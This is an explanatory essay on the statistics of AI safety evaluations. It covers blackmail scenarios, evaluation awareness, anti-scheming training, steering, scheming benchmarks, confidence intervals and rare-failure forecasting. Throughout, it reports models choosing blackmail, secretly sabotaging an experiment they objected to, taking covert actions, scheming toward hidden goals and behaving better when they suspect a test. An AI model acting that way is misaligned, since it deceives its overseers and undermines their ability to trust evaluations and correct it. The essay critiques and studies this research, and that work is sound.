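The trust text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate by 22.5 points (95% interval 13.8 to 31.2). Hryszko assigned the texts, so the text caused the drop, but it's less clear which part of it did. The trust text changes how the model's colleagues treat it and also includes the sentence "You are not being tested or evaluated". Separating the effects of these two changes would require a third text with only one of them.

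Hryszko also reports the predicted order (trust lowest, distrust highest) in the other three models, but GPT-4o's results show no order, and for Claude Opus 4 the order is based on 3, 4 and 6 runs. The drop from 96% in Anthropic's study to 2% in Hryszko's is far larger than any difference between the texts. Hryszko's version asks for a single response instead of a longer interaction, and he suggests that developers may also have trained their models against the published scenario.

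### Runs sorted by what the model says about the test

Anthropic's study also contains a comparison that nobody assigned. In one version, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, and the researchers then sorted the runs by its answer. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. (Both rates are below the 96% because they come from this altered version.)

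Many readers take this as the effect of believing that the situation is real. But the model produced both the statement and the decision in the same run, so something else in its reasoning may have led to both. Suppose that in half the runs the model's reasoning dwells on the threat. In those runs it says "real" 90% of the time and chooses blackmail 60% of the time. In the other half, the figures are 20% and 5%. Suppose also that the statement has no influence on the decision. Then

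$$P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{says real}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 50\%,$$

and the same calculation for runs in which it says "test" gives 11%. A large gap appears although belief has no effect. The direction could also be reversed, if a model that has already decided against blackmail is more inclined to call the situation a test.

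A later study by some of the same researchers is more cautious about such a split. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a scenario in which an AI company is about to run an experiment that the model has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 in which it said it might be in an evaluation, and 4 of the other 8. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates gives an interval for the difference of about −30 to +45 points, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Lynch and colleagues warn that the split is weak evidence. They also note that the model that sabotaged most also suspected a test most often, and that both might come from recognising the scenario.

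The same problem can arise when a tester analyses only some of the runs. Hryszko reports that the trust text lowered the share of Gemini's private notes with deceptive content from 98.4% to 82.8%. But Gemini wrote private notes in 62.5% of runs with the neutral text and in only 29% with the trust text, so, as Hryszko acknowledges, Gemini's behaviour determined which runs were compared.

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes *unprompted* awareness, where the model mentions a test without being asked, from *prompted* awareness, its ability to tell test data from real use when asked. A model could be good at telling them apart when asked but never mention a test unprompted.

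Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the outputs of six open models with their internal representations. For each model, they found a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that partly separates test questions from real users' messages. A judge model then scored 3,000 outputs per model for signs of evaluation awareness. The two measures were only weakly related, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model.

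That figure somewhat overstates the disconnection. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero, which limits how high the correlation could be. If a share $q$ of outputs score above zero and nearly all of those get the same score, even a perfect relation gives a correlation of only about $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$. This limit is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs scored above zero, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where 0.17% did. In most models, the correlations were also close to those for random directions, so the study gives little reason to treat a model's failure to mention a test as evidence that it has not detected one.

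### The anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper is about *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to the task, for example by secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They tested each model before and after this training, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which differed from the training tasks.

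After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Here the researchers set the condition by choosing which version of the model to train, so the fall is an effect of the training on behaviour in these tests. It is less certain that the trained model would behave as well outside a test, because its reasoning also mentioned more often that it was being evaluated.

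To test whether awareness of being evaluated explained the reduction in covert actions, the researchers added or removed statements about being tested in the model's reasoning and observed how it continued. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation and more common when it did not. They concluded that awareness may account for part of the reduction. This is better evidence than comparing runs by whether the model itself mentioned being tested, because the researchers controlled which runs contained the statements. However, inserting a sentence is an artificial way to give a model a belief, and the model may still recognise the test after such a sentence is removed.

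*Stated* awareness could explain the whole fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the model mentioned a test in at least 97% of runs after training. This assumes that runs with such a mention never contain covert actions and that the rate in all other runs stays the same, so the share of runs without a mention would have to shrink by a factor of 32.5. If the published share of runs with a mention is much lower than 97%, something else must have contributed, such as better behaviour or unstated awareness. The calculation cannot distinguish between these two.

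### Tests with evaluation awareness turned down

Testers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by adding a vector to its activations to shift them in a chosen direction, a technique called *steering*. Anthropic did this in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, described in the model's system card, the document that reports a model's tests at release. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that suppressing awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere.

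The system card offers two readings. Ordinary tests may make the model look safer than it would be in real use. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this in real use. thezvi thinks the second reading should not be difficult to test, for example by measuring how often the same internal signal appears during real attempts at misuse. He also notes that the steering reduced the model's statements about being tested more than it reduced its unspoken awareness, so the modest increases may understate the effect of removing awareness completely.

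Steering needs its own control condition, because it can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, which would count as safe in a blackmail test. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steer how much a model trusts its user in several scenarios, including the blackmail one. To check for such damage, they also test the steered models on harmless tasks, general knowledge and reasoning. A tester who suppresses evaluation awareness could do the same, and could also compare the results with those from a vector of equal size in a random direction.

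Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the *Agentic Misalignment* evaluation. But in a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results for an expanded version of the same tests. In all three scenarios, the model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent real situations.

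Training can also lower the rate of misbehaviour mainly on the test itself. Anthropic trained a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios similar to the evaluation, which lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include reasoning about values lowered it to 3%. However, training directly on similar prompts did not improve results on a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training data. A model that scores zero on this scenario may therefore be safer, may recognise the test, or may have learned this kind of test.

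### Changing one factor at a time

Most of these scenarios combine a goal, a threat, an opportunity and a hint about how to use it. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has 400 scenarios in which such factors can be switched on and off separately. In each, an agent with software tools has an ordinary task that it can finish honestly. The tester can add pressure, such as a warning that the agent's contract will end, and give the agent a long-term goal, such as making itself indispensable. "Scheming" means pursuing a misaligned goal and concealing it.

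A *factorial design* tests every combination of its factors, here pressure and a stated goal, each present or absent, for four conditions in total. With neither present, 22% to 32% of runs counted as scheming, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A stated goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% for the four models with published figures, and adding pressure to the goal changed the rate little.

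With 400 runs in each condition and rates near 25%, the interval for a difference is about ±6 points if the runs are independent. The 2-point effect of pressure could therefore be zero, but the 8.5-point effect probably isn't. Ruan and colleagues give an interval for each rate but not for the differences, which they could calculate by comparing the conditions scenario by scenario.

The large effect of the goal should be interpreted with caution. In one published example, the instructions tell the agent that its long-term goal is to establish persistent access for itself. An agent that does this is partly following instructions, so some of the increase is built into the definition. The selection of scenarios also favours the goal. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it when given a goal and a hint, so they may have discarded scenarios in which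 pressure would have led to scheming but a goal and a hint did not.

The labels are uncertain too. In a check against human labels, the judge model had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall. These three figures are possible together only if the judge labelled every run in the check as scheming, so the check does not show that it can recognise an honest run. The rate of 22% to 32% with all factors off may be largely false alarms.

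### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

A condition difference in percentage points is one of three common ways to compare two rates. With $p_0$ for the failure rate in the baseline and $p_1$ for the rate in the other condition,

$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

The *odds* are the number of failures per safe run. A failure rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The table applies the three measures to results from this section, always comparing the higher rate with the lower. The last row comes from SchemeArena, where o1 received either a light or a detailed hint about how to scheme.

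| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate | Difference in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 before and after training | 13% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 32.5 | 37 |
| o4-mini before and after training | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, neutral and trust text | 41.5% | 19.0% | 22.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, says "real" and says "test" | 55.1% | 6.5% | 48.6 | 8.5 | 18 |
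| o1, detailed and light hint | 98.0% | 70.9% | 27.1 | 1.4 | 20 |

The trust text lowered Gemini's rate by more percentage points than the anti-scheming training lowered o3's, but the training lowered the rate by a far larger factor. Both comparisons are correct, though o3's rate started at 13% and so could not have fallen by 22.5 points, as Gemini's did.

When rates are near 0%, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative change. If another round of training lowered o3's rate from 0.4% to 0.04%, the difference would be only 0.36 points, but 90% of the remaining failures would be gone. A ratio doesn't show the absolute size of a change. It would be 10 in this case and also for a fall from 50% to 5%, which would prevent far more failures. Ratios of very small rates are also imprecise. The published 0.4% could be rounded from anything between 0.35% and 0.45%, which alone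 means the ratio for o3 could be anywhere from about 29 to 37.

As failure rates approach 100%, the ratio between them can grow only slightly. The detailed hint multiplied o1's failure rate by only 1.4, but it cut the share of runs without scheming from 29.1% to 2.0%, a factor of 14. The ratio thus depends on whether the tester counts failures or safe runs. The odds ratio is 20 either way, but readers often take this to mean that failures became 20 times as common, when here they did not even double. A high starting rate also limits the difference in failure rates. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash already misused the tool with the alarming name in 77.8% of tasks, so its tool-naming sensitivity could not have exceeded 22.2 points.

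Readers who have both rates can calculate whichever measure they need. If a report gives only "a thirtyfold reduction" or only "12.6 points fewer", they can't work out how often the model still fails.

### Sixty scenarios in two conditions

Imagine a test with 60 scenarios, each run five times in a baseline condition and five times with a threat of replacement. The model fails in 9 of 300 baseline runs (3%) and in 36 of 300 runs with the threat (12%). The difference is 9 points, the ratio 4 and the odds ratio 4.4. If all 600 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

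$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{300}+\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{300}} \approx 0.021,$$

and the 95% interval would run from 4.8 to 13.2 points. But the 600 runs come from only 60 scenarios. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Number of scenarios | Failures in 5 baseline runs | Failures in 5 runs with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
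| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

Four scenarios account for 19 of the 27 additional failures. A different selection of scenarios might have included two like these, or eight, so the interval should account for this variation.

The remedy is to reduce each scenario to one number $d_i$, its failure rate with the threat minus its failure rate in the baseline. Miller recommends such a *paired* analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two conditions. With $n$ scenarios,

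$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d_i)}{n}} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 0.032.$$

The 0.25 is the standard deviation of the 60 differences. The interval now runs from 2.7 to 15.3 points, about one and a half times as wide as before. Because four scenarios account for most of the effect, a careful tester would also check the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios.

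It may seem odd that pairing widened the interval, since people usually pair data to make a comparison more precise. Two things changed at once. Treating the scenario as the unit widened the interval, and pairing then narrowed it again. A tester who calculated a clustered standard error for each condition and ignored the fact that both used the same scenarios would get 1.1 to 16.9. The gain from pairing follows from the formula

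$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_0^2+SE_1^2-2r\,SE_0\,SE_1},$$

where $SE_0$ and $SE_1$ are the clustered standard errors of the two rates and $r$ is the correlation between a scenario's rates in the two conditions. Here $r$ is about 0.45, mainly because two scenarios lead to failures with or without the threat. Miller suggests publishing this correlation beside the difference, its standard error and its interval.

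If the scenarios come in families, such as ten versions of one email plot, the family is the unit of analysis. The tester adds up the differences within each family before calculating the standard error, or uses a hierarchical bootstrap like METR's.

Running the same scenarios more times would narrow the interval only slightly, because random variation between runs contributes about a sixth of the variance of the difference in this example. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would be 3.2 to 14.8 points. Doubling the number of scenarios to 120, still with five runs each, would narrow it to about 4.6 to 13.4 points if the new scenarios behaved like the old ones.

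### These scenarios or scenarios like them

All these intervals except the first apply to a wider class of scenarios, of which the 60 are a sample. A tester may care only about the 60, for instance when checking whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all questions like them *generalized accuracy*. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

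For the fixed set of 60, only the variation between runs counts, and the interval is 6.5 to 11.5 points.

| What the tester assumes | 95% interval for the 9-point difference |
|---|---|
| The same 60 scenarios, run again | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| 600 independent runs | 4.8 to 13.2 |
| New scenarios of the same kind, paired | 2.7 to 15.3 |
| New scenarios of the same kind, pairing ignored | 1.1 to 16.9 |

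An interval that treats the runs as independent is too wide for a claim about the 60 scenarios and too narrow for a claim about others like them. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers can tell which kind of claim is meant from a sentence such as "the threat raised the failure rate by 9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.3, for scenarios of this kind)".

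Even the wider intervals are valid only if the tester drew the scenarios fairly from some larger class. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios that had already provoked scheming, so an interval from their 400 scenarios applies to other scenarios that would have passed the same filter.

### Mixed models

A *mixed model* estimates the effect of the condition and the variation between scenarios together. It is a regression, and for failures it usually works with the logarithm of the odds:

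$$\ln\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}} = \beta_0+\beta_1 x_c+u_i+v_i x_c.$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the chance of failure in scenario $i$ and condition $c$, and $x_c$ is 0 in the baseline and 1 with the threat. The *fixed effects*, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, are the same for every scenario. The *random effects*, $u_i$ and $v_i$, let scenarios differ in how prone they are to failure and in how much effect the threat has. The model assumes that the random effects come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread, rather than estimating each effect freely. The estimate for a scenario with few runs is therefore pulled towards the average.

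Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires additional assumptions, some of which the tester can check against the data.

The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. On two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, the tested AI models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, their results were consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. On logical fallacies, their results were less consistent when a question was repeated. In a safety test, this separation would show whether a 12% failure rate comes from a few scenarios that nearly always provoke failure or from occasional failures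 across all scenarios. Developers can trace the cause more easily when the failures are concentrated in a few scenarios.

The width of the interval depends on which random effects the tester includes. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) uses a mixed model to study how four features of an instruction file affect whether coding agents follow it. Its random effects for the run and the task, like $u_i$, shift only the overall rate of compliance. If a feature matters much more in some tasks than in others, the interval for its effect will be too narrow unless the model also has a term like $v_i$. In the example with 60 scenarios, where four scenarios account for most of the additional failures, leaving out $v_i$ would bring back much of the false precision that pairing removed.

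Readers can also mistake $e^{\beta_1}$, which is the odds ratio for a single scenario, for the odds ratio of the whole test. Suppose a threat multiplies the odds of failure by 9 in every scenario. In half the scenarios the failure rate rises from 1% to 8.3%, and in the other half from 50% to 90%. The average rises from 25.5% to 49.2%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.8. Both odds ratios are correct, but a reader who applied the 9 to the average baseline would expect a rate of 75%. The tester should therefore use the fitted model to calculate the average failure rate in each condition and report both rates with the odds ratio.

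With few failures, an ordinary mixed model may give unstable estimates or none at all. A Bayesian version adds a *prior*, which specifies how plausible different effects are before the data come in. It can work with fewer than 20 observations per test, but the prior then noticeably influences the result. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* repeats its analysis with normal priors whose standard deviations range from 0.5 to 5 on the log-odds scale. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 puts 95% of its weight on odds ratios between 0.38 and 2.7, so it would pull the odds ratio of 4.4 from the constructed test strongly towards 1. A standard deviation of 5 would hardly restrict the result. Reporting the estimate under several priors shows how much of it comes from the data.

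In the constructed test, 45 of 60 scenarios never produce a failure and a few almost always do once the threat is present. A normal distribution describes this pattern badly, and no choice of prior fixes that. The paired analysis needs enough scenarios but otherwise assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it is easier to explain. A mixed model is most useful when the test has several factors, unequal numbers of runs or scenarios nested in families.

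### Many comparisons

Testers usually compare more than two conditions. If a tester checks one difference at the usual 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of a false finding is 5%. With $k$ independent checks and no real effects, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^k$, which is 30% for 7 checks and 64% for 20. The *Bonferroni correction* keeps that chance at or below 5% by testing each difference at a level of 5% divided by the number of checks.

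*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible programming tasks and followed up with one of eight messages, including a calm one, an urgent one and one that shamed the model. Each message had 20 runs. Comparing the other seven messages with the calm one on five outcomes takes 35 tests, so the corrected p-value threshold is 0.0014.

The message labelled "pressure" produced wording typical of shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs, against none with the calm message. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.00015, below the corrected threshold. Openly honest wording fell from 7 of 20 runs to none (p ≈ 0.008), which is below the usual threshold but not the corrected one. The urgent message led to shortcut wording in 3 of 20 runs (p = 0.23), so Usman's description of its effect as intermediate has little support. These p-values are too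 low because the 20 runs come from only four tasks.

Passing the corrected bar does not establish what caused the difference. The pressure message told the model that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so it gave permission as well as pressure. The scoring rule also counts two of the message's phrases, "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", as signs of a shortcut, so a model that merely repeated the message would have counted as a failure.

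In a second batch of 20 runs with the same message, the rate was 40% instead of 55%. A difference this large is ordinary between batches of 20 runs. The largest of several observed effects is also an overestimate on average, because it is often the largest partly by chance, so a rerun usually gives a smaller figure.

Hryszko corrected for testing six kinds of content in the models' private notes, which gives a significance threshold of 0.0083. But he also compared two texts with the neutral one in four models, which makes 48 comparisons and a threshold of about 0.001. Grok-4's drop in moral reasoning under the distrust text (p = 0.002) meets the first threshold but not the second. Statisticians disagree about how many comparisons to correct for together, so a report should state how many the tester made, including those that found no significant difference.

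In a second experiment, Hryszko tested whether the trust text works only if Gemini can write private notes. The text lowered coercion from 42% to 20% with notes, and from 42.4% to 35% without them. He supports his conclusion with a p-value of 0.018, but that value comes from comparing only the two rates under the trust text, 20% and 35%. The conclusion depends on the difference between the two reductions, 22 points and 7.4 points. That difference is 14.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 33. With 100 runs in each condition, the experiment was too small to show that notes matter.

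Searching for striking scenarios also involves many comparisons, even if nobody calculates a p-value. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that provoke failures, and developed the one about the AI company's experiment mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then ran the finished scenario 20 times on each model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11 secret interventions are not just a chance result picked from many attempts. Ten of the other eleven models never intervened secretly in a combined 200 runs, but for most of them, nobody had searched as hard for a scenario that would provoke a failure. Lynch and colleagues therefore advise against ranking the models by these rates.

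## Repeated prompts: reporting rare failures and tests with none

In the test by Lynch and colleagues, ten models each completed 20 runs without secretly changing the experiment. Their failure rates may still be above zero, because a model that secretly changes the experiment in one run out of ten would have a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without doing so. A report on a test without failures therefore needs to give an upper limit on the failure rate, and readers need a way to estimate from that limit how many failures could occur in use.

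### What no failures in n runs shows

If a model fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is called the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

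| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If a test finds no failures in 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for the same result ends at 1.3%, so a report should state which method it uses.

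The bound is sensitive to small decisions about scoring. One failure in 300 runs would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%, so a tester who dismisses a single ambiguous run as a glitch makes the model look much safer. If the judge model finds no failures but detects only 80% of real ones, the bound on the real rate is 1.25% instead of 1%.

If the 300 runs are 30 attempts at each of ten scenarios, the 1% applies only to further runs of those ten. As many as 26% of other scenarios of the same kind could provoke failures.

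### From a failure rate to failures in use

If a model has the same chance $p$ of failing at every use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and $N$ = 100,000, the probability of at least one failure is $1-0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$, and the expected number of failures is $Np = 10$. A test of 300 runs would produce no failures 97% of the time. To put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

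The expected number of failures, $Np$, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when $Np$ is far below 1. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Their footnote treats the two quantities as equal, but the expected number is one a day, while the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

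Uses are rarely independent. Suppose that one company in 100 has set up the model in a way that makes it fail once in 100 uses, and that it never fails elsewhere. The average rate is again 1 in 10,000. If each of the 100,000 uses comes from a separately chosen random company, the formula still holds. If they all come from one randomly chosen company, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1,000. The expected number of failures is 10 either way, so it is the safer figure to report when nobody knows how failures cluster.

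### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Safety benchmarks usually test a model on each question once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeats the same questions many times. This method is based on how engineers use heat and vibration to expose weak electronic parts. Here the stress is mainly the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word.

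The test used four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) and 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. For comparison with ordinary benchmarks, each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0. It then answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each answer.

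Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial with failure probability $p$. The number of failures $K$ in $n$ answers then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The main finding is that two models with nearly the same benchmark score failed at different rates under repetition.

| Temperature 0 | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
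|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style score, 3 answers per prompt | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failure rate, 100 answers per prompt | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| – harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| – no explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| – incoherent | 6.1% | 0.0% |

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma's rate is 2.5 times GPT-OSS's if all three kinds count, 4.3 times if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times if everything except incoherent answers counts. The judge also had to mark any answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal, even if the answer was safe and academic in tone. Some of Gemma's 14.1% may therefore reflect its style rather than a danger.

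The benchmark scores look much better than the failure rates, and repetition alone cannot explain the difference, because collecting more answers does not in itself lower an average score. An answer scores 1 if it is safe, 0.5 if a refusal is missing and 0 if it is harmful or incoherent. At the rates in the table, the average would be about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Gemma's 270 answers in the short test should therefore have lost about 34 points, but they lost about 6, a gap too large to be chance. The two tests probably scored answers differently.

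*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), another version of the study, supports this reading. It directly reports the failure rates from the short test, which were between 7% and 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth. Three answers per prompt were evidently enough to tell the worst model from the others.

Repetition helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three answers have a 14% chance of including at least one failure, and 100 answers have a 99.4% chance. Accordingly, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the longer test for all four models. That share reflects the number of attempts more than the model, so it should not be compared between tests of different lengths.

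The temperature results do not fit the idea of stress well. In a preliminary study, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main study, the failure rates of three models barely changed, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose to 0.8.

At temperature 0, 100 answers to one prompt may be nearly identical, so each model's 9,000 answers could contain little more information than 90. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1 point for the 11.7-point gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS. If all answers to a prompt were alike, the interval would run from about 2 to 22 points (ignoring that both models had the same prompts). The gap is probably real in either case, but its size is much less certain than it would be with 9,000 independent answers.

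Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by a number of queries to get about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,820 for GPT-OSS. These figures assume that real users send the same kind of prompts as those in the test. If one real prompt in 1,000 resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, Gemma would fail about 20 times per 100,000 queries.

### Queries that fail once in thousands of answers

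Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries, without using any trick to get around the model's refusals. The table compares the results with those from a single answer per query at the least random setting.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, 1 attempt | Queries with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
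| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are level after one attempt but ten percentage points apart after 10,000. Each figure is the share of queries that produced at least one unsafe answer, so a query counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its answers were safe.

With this many samples per query, even rare errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of safe queries. The low figure for Olmo 3 implies that the judge made such mistakes far less often on that model's answers, but the error rate could differ between models. A person should read the flagged answers before anyone reports such a figure.

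A model's failure rate on one query is also a poor guide to its failure rate on the same question worded differently. Angell and colleagues took 309 of the queries, had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each rewording. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Even 10,000 safe answers to one wording would therefore not show that the model handles the request safely.

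### Forecasting the worst query in a larger deployment

A developer can test perhaps 1,000 queries, while users may send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mainly from Anthropic, try to predict how badly a model will do on the worst of the users' queries. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can measure this even if the model has never failed, for example by calculating the probability that it gives a particular harmful answer.

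Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. $Q(100)$ marks off the top 1% of queries and is a rough forecast of the worst query in 100. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line, $a\psi+b$. This holds if the maximum score in a large sample follows a *Gumbel distribution*, one of three forms that extreme value theory allows for the maximum of many independent draws. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ and solving for the score gives

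$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n+b}{a}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad -\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

with $k=-1/a$ and $C=e^{b/a}$. (The formula for the score in the paper has the wrong sign before $b$.) Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives $Q(100)$ = 0.0001 and $Q(1{,}000)$ = 0.001. $-\ln Q$ then falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying 6.9 by 0.75 twice gives 3.9 for 100,000 queries, an elicitation probability of about 2%. Multiplying the probability by ten for each tenfold increase in queries would have given 10%.

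The same line supports two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $N$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i).$$

This generalizes the formula $1-(1-p)^N$, which assumes that all uses are equally risky. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one.

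To test the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared it with the actual worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

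| Forecast for the dangerous topics | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| At least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's forecast for the worst query was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The average error fell from about 2.0 in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

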